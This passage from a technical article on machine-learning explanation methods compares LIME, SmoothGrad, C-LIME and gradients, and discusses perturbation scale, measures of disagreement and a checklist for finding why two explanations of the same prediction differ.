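Higher-order terms break the equality. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3. LIME gives each feature 1/4 with a very wide kernel and 1 as the kernel width approaches 0.

The default kernel width of 0.25 is close to the wide case. With 72 segments, as in one of the example images, the kernel lowers the average share of segments removed from 50% to only about 49%. For a nearly quadratic model, default image LIME therefore approximates the gradient about halfway to the reference image rather than at x. If the model's gradients are available, integrated gradients with the same reference image are the appropriate comparison for LIME.

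### Words in text LIME

In text, the smallest change the sampler can make is to delete one word completely. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes LIME's default sampler. It draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, then chooses which words and removes every occurrence of each. In a long document, two words are each present in half the samples but present together in a third, so their correlation is about 1/3.

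The difference of means would be misleading here. If a model's output is 1 when the word "good" is present and 0 otherwise, then for any other word, the mean output also differs by about 1/3 between samples with and without that word. The regression corrects for this and returns a coefficient of 1 for "good" and 0 for every other word.

The researchers also analyze linear models on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF scores each word by its frequency in the document, gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents, and scales the document's scores to a vector of length 1. For a word with score φⱼ and model coefficient aⱼ, they derive an approximate LIME coefficient of 1.36 aⱼφⱼ for a very wide kernel, while the gradient times the input would be aⱼφⱼ. The factor of 1.36 arises because deleting some words raises the scores of the remaining words.

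The figure of 1.36 comes from putting the average share of words kept into the scaling formula instead of averaging over the shares. For a long document in which all words have similar scores, and a model whose coefficients average zero over those words, we can calculate the factor directly. Let u be the share of words a sample keeps. A given word is present with probability u, and its score is then φⱼ/√u. The other words' indicators reveal u, so the regression in effect compares samples with the same u. If ψ(u) is their kernel weight, the factor is

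$$\frac{\int_0^1 \psi(u)\, \sqrt{u}\,(1-u)\, du}{\int_0^1 \psi(u)\, u\,(1-u)\, du}$$

This is 1.6 for a very wide kernel, about 1.31 at the default width of 0.25, and 1 in the narrow limit. That would explain why Mardaoui and Garreau were surprised to find that a formula derived for wide kernels matched experiments at the default width. The software multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the default width appears in the code as 25.

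If the coefficients don't average zero, the scaling can also change signs. Deleting one word from the same document raises all the other scores slightly, and the resulting occlusion difference is approximately

$$\phi_j \left( a_j - \frac{\bar{a}}{2} \right)$$

where ā is the average coefficient over the document's words. In a document full of strongly positive words, a mildly positive word has a negative occlusion difference, because deleting it leaves relatively more of the strong ones. The gradient with respect to the TF-IDF scores would be positive for the same word.

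Changing the kernel width can also reverse a coefficient's sign. In the researchers' example, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

Partial removal isn't an available remedy for text. Gaudel and colleagues state that S-LIME can't be defined for text because it needs a model that accepts inputs from a continuous space. Many language models convert words into continuous vectors internally, and a user with access to those vectors could compute gradients or fade a word's vector toward a reference. But the intermediate vectors would generally not correspond to any word, and someone who can only submit text couldn't test them. For a surrogate that deletes words, the appropriate check is to delete each word in turn and record the change in output.

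## Choosing the perturbation scale

Two teams that use the same noise, features and outputs must still agree on σ. A small σ has the advantage that its target doesn't depend on the method's settings. Gaudel and colleagues defend gradients for this reason, since each slope has a definite meaning.

A larger perturbation scale may suit the user's question better. A loan applicant wants to know what a realistic cut in debt would do, but the derivative may accurately predict the effect of a change of only a few cents. Smilkov and colleagues argued that when partial derivatives fluctuate with changes in the input too small to see, a local average of the gradient is more meaningful than the gradient at one point. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case for uncertain inputs. A person's weight varies during the day and bathroom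 scales can be wrong, so an attribution for a range of weights may be more useful than one for a single reading.

But a larger region can also mix places where the model behaves differently. In an example from the same paper, the output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At (−0.2, 2), raising x₂ lowers the output, and the partial derivative is −4. C-LIME's expected slope for feature 2 is

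$$12\, \Phi(x_1/\sigma) - 4$$

which is −3.73 at σ = 0.1 but +1.05 at σ = 1. The wide fit has the wrong sign for any small change in x₂, because 42% of its samples come from the other side of the boundary.

### How fast explanations change between inputs

Stability is the usual argument for a larger σ. Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues bounds how fast the expected explanation can change as the input moves. The printed bound is G/(2σ) per unit of distance, where G is the greatest length of the model's gradient.

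The function f(t) = |t| shows that the constant ½ is too small. Its derivative is −1 or 1, so G = 1. The averaged gradient is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, which changes at x = 0 at a rate of

$$\frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{1}{\sigma} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

To find the error, take two inputs x and x′ a distance δ apart, and let p and p′ be the densities of their perturbed copies. Then

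$$\| \mathrm{SG}_\sigma(x) - \mathrm{SG}_\sigma(x') \| = \left\| \int \nabla f(a)\, [p(a) - p'(a)]\, da \right\| \le G \int |p(a) - p'(a)|\, da$$

The last integral in the proof is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, not equal to it as the proof claims. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by δ/(2σ), so restoring the missing factor of 2 gives G/σ. For two Gaussians, the integral is exactly 2[2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1], which is at most √(2/π) δ/σ. The correct constant is therefore √(2/π), and the example of |t| rules out a smaller one.

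Halving σ still doubles the bound, so the guarantee disappears as σ goes to zero. The bound that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derive for smoothed Shapley values, another kind of attribution, also grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks.

Explanations can remain stable even without the theorem's guarantee. If the model's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the averaged gradient also changes by at most L at any σ. In the running example, G = 2.5 and L = 8, so the theorem gives a tighter bound than L only when σ is above 0.25. The explanation's actual maximum rate of change is 8 exp(−8σ²), which is 7.4 at σ = 0.1 and 1.1 at σ = 0.5. A small scale is risky mainly for models whose gradients change abruptly, such as ReLU networks near a kink.

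The theorem doesn't cover C-LIME for models with jumps, but we can limit how fast C-LIME's slope changes by bounding the second derivative of the average output. For one feature and outputs between 0 and 1, the slope can change at a rate of up to 0.48/σ², so halving σ quadruples the bound.

In the 2021 robustness experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, neighboring inputs differed by a standard deviation of only 0.1 per feature, and the distances between their explanations approached zero on all three datasets. On the bankruptcy data, smaller perturbation variances needed fewer perturbations to get there. The theorem concerns expected explanations, while the measured distances also include sampling error, which shrinks as σ does for smooth networks, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. The distances also weren't scaled by the size of the explanations. Where a classifier is confident,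 its probability is nearly flat, so two explanations can be close because both are near zero.

### A fixed share of the input range

SmoothGrad's usual noise level, 10% to 20% of the input range, is chosen for visual clarity, and Smilkov and colleagues noted that the ideal level depends on the input. Users may pick the scale whose explanation matches their expectations. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the same risk of bias in choosing LIME's kernel width, because the best available strategy was to try several widths and see whether the explanations made sense.

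The convention also produces samples outside the range of valid inputs. If pixel values are spread evenly over their range, the expected share of perturbed values outside it is about 0.80σ, where σ is a fraction of the range. That is 8% at the lower end of the convention and 16% at the upper end. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their proportion as high as 12.6%. SmoothGrad and C-LIME are still equal if they use the same out-of-range samples, but both then partly describe the model's behavior on inputs that can't occur.

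The rule transfers poorly to tabular data. Evenly spread pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.29 times their range, so the rule sets σ to between 0.35 and 0.7 standard deviations. A normally distributed feature in a table of 1,000 rows has a range of about 6.5 standard deviations, so the same rule sets σ to between 0.65 and 1.3 standard deviations. A single outlier would widen the range and raise σ further.

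### The scale with the best linear fit

Another rule is to choose the scale with the highest R² (the share of variance explained), as Gaudel and colleagues did in their 2022 comparison of S-LIME and LIME. Besides the tabular and image models, they tested three smooth or nearly smooth classifiers on two time-series datasets, limiting each explanation to six segments.

| Model | FordA, S-LIME | FordA, LIME | StarlightCurves, S-LIME | StarlightCurves, LIME |
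|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on shapelets | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Learning Shapelets | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

An average over inputs hides large differences in the best scale. For three StarlightCurves inputs to the same ResNet, S-LIME's R² peaked at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold spread. For the logistic regression, one scale was best for every input. Here σ is the largest fraction by which S-LIME fades a segment, so these values are not interchangeable with Gaussian standard deviations.

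For a smooth model without a limit on the number of features, this rule has no optimum above zero. The linear part of the output has variance σ²‖∇f‖² and the quadratic part has variance σ⁴‖H‖²/2, so at small scales

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|H\|^2 / 2}$$

R² tends to 1 as σ shrinks, provided the gradient isn't zero. The rule then selects the smallest available scale, where the explanation is close to the gradient. If the surrogate is limited to six segments, R² instead tends to those segments' share of the squared gradient, so it can peak at a larger scale if fewer segments matter there. This could explain the ResNet's different optima, as could rounding in the network's outputs at the smallest scales.

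A low R² doesn't imply a wrong slope. The model f(t) = t + 5t² has a gradient of 1 at zero, and C-LIME's expected slope is 1 at every scale. At σ = 0.5, R² is only 0.07. The running example shows the opposite error:

| σ | Expected slopes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (1.96, 1.50) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (1.85, 1.49) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | (1.45, 1.47) | 0.97 |
| 0.29 | (1.02, 1.44) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | (0.27, 1.32) | 0.80 |
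| 0.7 | (0.04, 1.17) | 0.82 |
| 1 | (0.00, 0.91) | 0.75 |

At σ = 0.29, the surrogate explains 90% of the variance, but the slope for feature 1 is half its gradient and the ranking has reversed. R² depends mostly on whatever moves the output most at that scale, so the overall fit can be good even when one slope has a large error.

Gaudel and colleagues also found that coverage of the segments the model uses peaked at about the same scale as R². This supports R² as a guide to which features matter, but is little evidence about the size of their slopes.

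Too few samples can inflate R² as well. With ten features and 30 samples, a linear fit to pure noise has an expected R² of 0.34. Han and colleagues observed in 2022 that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations didn't hold out perturbations for validation, so they could overfit. Anyone who chooses a scale by R² should calculate it on samples that the fit didn't use.

### Fit against stability in OptiLIME

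In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) choose the largest kernel width that reaches a requested R², 0.9 in their examples. They found that as the width grows, R² falls and repeated runs agree more closely, so the largest acceptable width gives the most repeatable explanation at the requested R². They measure repeatability by testing whether several LIME runs select the same variables and return statistically equal coefficients. Because both measures are noisy, the method searches for the width with Bayesian optimization.

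Their case study used 79 features from NHANES I, a US health survey, and a boosted-tree model of the risk of death over twenty years. With a target R² of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search had chosen a wider neighborhood for the older person, which may explain some of the difference between the two coefficients. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

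The stability in Theorem 2 concerns expected explanations at nearby inputs, not agreement between repeated runs. More samples can improve that agreement but not the stability.

The trade-off between R² and repeatability may not exist for C-LIME. Visani and colleagues reason that regression coefficients become less certain when the inputs are less spread out. That is true if the residuals stay the same size, but for a smooth model the residuals shrink faster than the spread of the inputs. With equally weighted samples around x, a smaller σ therefore improves both R² and repeatability until noise or rounding in the outputs dominates. This doesn't hold for LIME's own sampler, where a narrow kernel leaves few effective samples, or for tree models, whose jumps don't shrink.

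OptiLIME also relies on R² falling steadily as the width grows. In the running example, R² dips to 0.80 at σ = 0.5 and recovers to 0.82 at 0.7. If the target is 0.81, three scales meet it, at about 0.44, 0.59 and 0.80, and nothing in the search would favor the largest. Gaudel and colleagues likewise found that LIME's R² didn't always change steadily with the width on the wine data.

### Matching the model's frequencies

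*Green LIME* still described the choice of kernel width as an open discussion in 2025. A rule published that year, by Mehrpanah and colleagues, applies to the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They show that its attributions can contradict each other at different noise scales, and propose the scale at which the band of frequencies passed by the method best matches the model's own frequencies. For Gaussian noise, this means maximizing

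$$\sigma^{5/2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ (\partial_j f(x+\varepsilon))^2 \right]$$

for a pixel, an image or a whole dataset. "Optimal" here means extracting the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would consider it relevant.

Under their filter formula, the best scale for a wave of frequency ω is about 0.79/ω. In the running example, this gives 0.20 for feature 1 and 0.79 for feature 2, so ranking the features at their separate scales would compare effects over different distances. Also, squared gradients of a single wave don't cancel, so at the origin the exact quantity above keeps rising with σ and has no maximum. Mehrpanah and colleagues blend the image with noise instead of only adding noise, which may produce a maximum in practice, but that maximum depends on the blending as well as the model.

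### Reporting a curve over scales

No single scale serves every purpose. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues implies that, unless the model is linear, a linear explanation that is accurate over one neighborhood must fail over some other. In the running example, the surrogate fitted at σ = 0.05 is nearly perfect at that scale. For perturbations with σ = 1, its squared error is about four times the variance of the output, so predicting a constant would be more accurate. Han and colleagues tested their theorem by comparing binary with continuous perturbations, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines with scale.

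We therefore recommend plotting the explanation against σ, with one line per feature. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose such a plot as a diagnostic for their own method. *BayLIME* instead summarizes sensitivity to the kernel width in one number, based on how much the explanation changes between widths within a chosen range. That number doesn't show at which widths the explanation changes. In the running example, the plot would show the two lines crossing at σ ≈ 0.2, so a reader who cares about smaller changes would rank feature 1 first and a reader who cares about larger ones would rank feature 2 first.

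Changing σ by a factor of two at each step is usually fine enough to start with. Using the same standard Gaussian draws u at every scale, with inputs x + σu, avoids jumps in the curve caused by new random draws. The plot should show the standard error and held-out R² for each point, and the input gradient, if available, at σ = 0.

Each scale needs its own queries, so eight scales with 1,000 samples each take 8,000 queries. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues instead reweight one set of samples for every bandwidth, but for C-LIME with ten features, reweighting Gaussian samples to half their original scale reduces the effective sample size to 1.6% of the original.

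If the report has room for only one explanation, the user should fix σ before seeing any results, based on the size of the changes in question. σ can differ between features, since SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree for any invertible covariance matrix. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest a positive bandwidth for volatile features such as weight or temperature and a bandwidth near zero for fixed features such as age. C-LIME's bandwidth can't be exactly zero, because a regression can't estimate the slope of a feature that doesn't vary in the samples.

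## Finding the cause of a measured disagreement

Two teams can agree on σ in advance, explain the same prediction and still get different numbers. A few reruns can usually identify the cause, because each possible cause responds differently to a new random seed, a larger sample or a smaller σ. The teams first need a measure of disagreement that doesn't exaggerate or hide it.

### Measures of disagreement

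The usual measures come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom thought that the importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. The six measures therefore use only ranks and signs. Four of them compare the k features with the largest absolute values in each explanation:

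- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both the same position and the same sign.

The other two work on any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two explanations' feature rankings, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

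The interviewees had a point about LIME and SHAP, whose values have different meanings. But the input gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return a change in output per unit of a feature, so ignoring the values throws away information. Take two invented explanations of the same prediction:

$$A = (0.502,\ 0.501,\ 0.500,\ 0.499,\ 0.498), \qquad B = (0.498,\ 0.499,\ 0.500,\ 0.501,\ 0.502)$$

The slopes differ by at most 0.004, but the order of the features is reversed. The last column of the table compares A with a copy whose slopes are all halved, which a ridge penalty might cause.

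| Measure | A and B | A and half of A |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, excluding ties | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99998 | 1 |
| Distance, relative to the length of A | 0.6% | 50% |

*Invented data.*

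A and B have the lowest possible rank correlation. Their sign agreement is only 0.33, even though every slope in both explanations is positive, because a feature counts only if it is in both top-k lists. We recommend reporting a distance and a cosine similarity alongside any rank measure. A reversed pair of features should count as a disagreement only if, in both explanations, the two slopes differ by more than about two standard errors of their difference.

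Near-ties also matter on real data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated SHAP runs and found cases where the numerical differences were small but the top three features kept changing. But near-ties don't explain everything. On two datasets the leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs, while on a third, GMSC, it stayed first in only 70% or 80%, depending on how the runs sampled background data.

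### Six checks in order

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units. Each team should print the model's output at x. If one gets 0.9 and the other 2.2, they are probably explaining a probability and its log-odds. They should also check the class, the scaling of the features and whether a feature is a number or an on/off indicator.
2. Repeat the sampled explanations with about ten new seeds, and compare the disagreement with the spread between runs.
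3. Increase the sample size. Four times as many samples should halve the spread.
4. Set the penalty to zero and make sure the surrogate has an intercept.
5. Halve σ several times and record the slopes at each scale.
6. Compare the results with the exact gradient at x. If it isn't available, a central difference, (f(x + heⱼ) − f(x − heⱼ))/(2h), where eⱼ is a step of 1 in feature j, estimates one entry from two queries.

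Sarpong and Commey's protocol for investigating disagreement also begins with checks of the output and feature granularity. The order of the later steps matters because one cause can hide another. For example, with a fixed penalty, lowering σ can push the surrogate away from the gradient.

The second step requires several runs because a single pair of runs can mislead in either direction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much LIME and SHAP explanations change when numerical features are discretized, and compared LIME's change with its variation between reruns. With five or more bins, LIME's change was no larger than that variation. Most of the study's tests were still statistically significant, because 120 paired instances are enough to detect small systematic shifts. Comparing one LIME run with another would not have distinguished such a shift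 from noise.

The table lists what each cause looks like on its own.

| Cause | New seed | More samples | Smaller scale | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Changes | Falls as 1/√n | Falls for smooth models | The average over many seeds is stable |
| Smoothing gap | Stable | Unchanged | Falls to about a quarter per halving of σ | Absent for linear and quadratic models |
| Uniform ridge penalty, fixed λ | Stable | Unchanged | Slopes shrink to zero | Direction is the same as without the penalty |
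| Missing intercept | Stable | Unchanged | Persists if the inputs are uncentered | Adding a constant to the output changes the slopes |
| Probability against log-odds | Stable | Unchanged | Ratio of the slopes tends to p(1 − p) | The outputs at x differ |
| Step function | Stable once n is large | Unchanged | Surrogate slope may rise before falling to zero | Every sampled gradient is zero, but the slope isn't |
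| Binary features | Stable | Unchanged | Persists at any kernel width | Slopes approach occlusion differences |

Real cases can be harder to diagnose. In LIME's software, the penalty weakens as n grows, so a larger sample shifts the slopes' average over seeds as well as reducing their spread. Sampling noise alone would leave that average roughly unchanged. For a ReLU network, the gap may barely change over several halvings of σ, then disappear almost at once when the samples no longer reach the nearest kink.

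The surrogate's R² is a poor test for binned features, because a better fit to the bins doesn't bring the slopes closer to a derivative. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's R² stayed nearly constant across conditions with different attributions, and it rose when LIME's own discretization was turned back on.

### Probabilities and log-odds

For a two-class model, let p be the probability of one class and m = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which many libraries call the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax output from the gradients of the scores that enter it. With two classes, their formula reduces to

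$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\, \nabla m$$

The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Because it is the same for every feature, the two gradients have the same feature ranking, signs and direction at any single point, but their lengths can differ greatly.

The formula concerns the log-odds, which equal the difference between the two class scores. Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same function of the input to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each score's gradient arbitrarily. A team that can only query probabilities therefore can't recover the gradient of a single score, however many samples it uses. The team with the code has to differentiate the difference between the scores rather than a single score.

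Over a neighborhood, p(1 − p) varies, so explanations of the log-odds and the probability can point in different directions, as they did for the price and its logarithm. Applying the σ² expansion of the smoothing gap to p(1 − p)∇m gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\nabla p(x+\varepsilon)]}{p(1-p)} \approx \kappa\, \nabla m + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \nabla(\Delta m) + \sigma^2 (1-2p)\, H \nabla m$$

where p, m and its Hessian H are evaluated at x, and κ is a number close to 1 that is the same for all features. An explanation of the log-odds also contains the first two terms, with κ = 1. To this order, only the last term can turn one explanation away from the other. It is zero for logistic regression, which has no curvature in its log-odds, and at p = 0.5. It changes sign as p passes 0.5.

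Suppose the log-odds are ln(1/9) + x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.5x₂², so that p = 0.1 at the origin. The gradient there is (1, 0.9) for the log-odds and (0.090, 0.081) for the probability, and both rank feature 1 first. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the expected explanation of the log-odds is still (1, 0.9), but for the probability it is about (0.106, 0.112), which puts feature 2 first.

To correct the mismatch, the team with the surrogate should convert every output to log-odds before fitting. Converting afterwards gives a different answer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example with two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and then converting gives 1.05. The conversion fails if the interface rounds a probability to exactly 0 or 1.

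In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference to the input, depends on the output being explained. The test compared rankings of prompt tokens for a language model's answers to 120 questions. The mean rank correlation was 0.62 between explanations of the logit and the probability, 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The last figure is the most informative because the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of ln p, so the two gradients are parallel at every point on the path. In exact arithmetic, the averaging must therefore have produced the disagreement. We would expect averaging over a narrow Gaussian neighborhood to have a smaller effect than averaging along a long path from an all-zero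 embedding.

Researchers haven't always controlled for which output is being explained. In 2024, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* noted that attribution methods generally did not clearly distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities, and found that gradient methods' results varied considerably between the two. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all the methods it compares on a given model to explain the same output, so that the effect of the choice of output isn't confused with the quality of the attributions.

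### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the function in the running example is the log-odds of a two-class model, and the input to explain is the origin. Team A has the code and reports the gradient of the log-odds, (2, 1.5). Team B can only query the probability. It fits a linear surrogate with an intercept to 100 Gaussian perturbations at σ = 0.5, with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.05. Its expected slopes are about (0.05, 0.25), so the teams rank the features differently, and their values for feature 1 differ by a factor of 40.

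The first problem is that the teams use different units. When they print the output at the origin, team A gets 0 and team B gets 0.5. Team B converts its outputs to log-odds and refits, which raises the expected slopes to (0.23, 1.10) but still leaves feature 2 ranked first.

Team B then tries new seeds. The slopes vary with standard errors of about 0.08 for feature 1 and 0.06 for feature 2, but they differ from the gradient by 1.77 and 0.40, so noise can't explain either difference. With 10,000 samples, the standard errors fall to 0.008 and 0.006, and the average slopes stay the same.

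Removing the penalty gives slopes of 0.27 and 1.32. Both are a fifth larger than before, so their ratio and the ranking don't change. Team B also adds 10 to all the log-odds and gets the same slopes, which confirms that the intercept works.

The remaining possible cause is the scale. The table shows the expected slopes as team B halves σ, and the slopes it would have seen with the penalty still in place.

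| σ | Slopes, no penalty | Slopes, λ = 0.05 | Cosine similarity to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.271, 1.324) | (0.226, 1.103) | 0.748 |
| 0.25 | (1.213, 1.454) | (0.674, 0.808) | 0.973 |
| 0.125 | (1.765, 1.488) | (0.420, 0.354) | 0.998 |
| 0.0625 | (1.938, 1.497) | (0.140, 0.108) | 1.000 |
| 0.03125 | (1.984, 1.499) | (0.038, 0.029) | 1.000 |

*The cosine similarity is the same with and without the penalty.*

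Without the penalty, the gap for feature 1 shrinks from −1.73 to −0.79, −0.24, −0.06 and −0.02 as σ is repeatedly halved. The first halving reduces the gap only to about half, because σ = 0.5 is too large for the σ² rule, but the last two each reduce it to about a quarter. Feature 1 moves into first place between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.125.

Team B could have reached this diagnosis without seeing team A's gradient. The last three changes in team B's slope for feature 1 are 0.55, 0.17 and 0.05, and the ratio between successive changes approaches four. Team B can therefore estimate the limit by adding a third of the last change to the last slope. With unrounded values, this gives 2.00 for feature 1 and 1.50 for feature 2, which matches team A's gradient.

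The third column shows why team B has to remove the penalty first. With λ = 0.05, the slope for feature 1 rises briefly and then falls toward zero, so team B might have concluded that smaller perturbations made its explanation worse.

The different outputs and the penalty account for most of the initial difference in feature 2's slope. For feature 1, they account for only 0.22 of the 1.95 difference, and the smoothing gap accounts for the rest. The smoothing gap alone causes the ranking disagreement at σ = 0.5.

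### Published comparisons of LIME and gradients

The 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and images. For the tabular data, the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, ending with 3,000 for LIME and 1,500 for SmoothGrad. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the disagreement on those datasets. In describing their setup, they explain how they chose the sample size but do not mention varying the perturbation scale.

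On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad and disagreed strongly with the gradient times the input. The disagreement comes from multiplying each entry by the feature's value, not from sampling or smoothing, because both explanations use the same gradient at the same point. Some of the disagreement in the study is therefore a difference in units, which the first check would have found. The agreement with SmoothGrad suggests that smoothing had little effect on the ranking at the scale used, but rank measures can't show how much the two explanations differed in value.

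On the news articles, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6. LIME deletes whole words from the articles, while a gradient describes the effect of small changes in the vectors that represent those words, so we would not expect the two to agree even with unlimited samples. Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement may increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. Both suggestions are plausible, but more features also mean more near-ties, and more complex models tend to have larger smoothing gaps. Rank measures at a single scale can't separate these effects.

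*ECSEL* (2026) reports much closer agreement. It trains a classifier whose formula is a sum of products of powers of the features, which gives an exact expression for the model's local sensitivity. Across 200 test cases, LIME's ranking had a mean correlation of 0.997 with the exact result, and the signs of all the major features matched. The paper attributes this close agreement to applying LIME directly to a model with a simple structure. Agreement was weaker for neural networks. Because the paper gives one overall correlation for the exact comparison, not one for each kernel width, the weaker agreement for neural networks could come from the smoothing gap, LIME's feature encoding or the different models.

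The same paper compares LIME explanations from individual seeds with the classifier's global feature ranking and finds correlations from 0.46 to 0.66. The spread shows that the choice of seed affects the explanation. The generally low correlations are harder to interpret, because a local explanation can differ from a global ranking even when both are correct.

Other recent studies vary something other than the scale. Nguyen varies the output, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* varies the bins, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* repeats the sampling. Of the comparisons discussed here, only the 2022 experiment by Han and colleagues follows an explanation toward the input gradient as σ shrinks. In that experiment, LIME grouped with occlusion and gradient times input rather than with the plain gradient, as expected of a method that switches features on and off.
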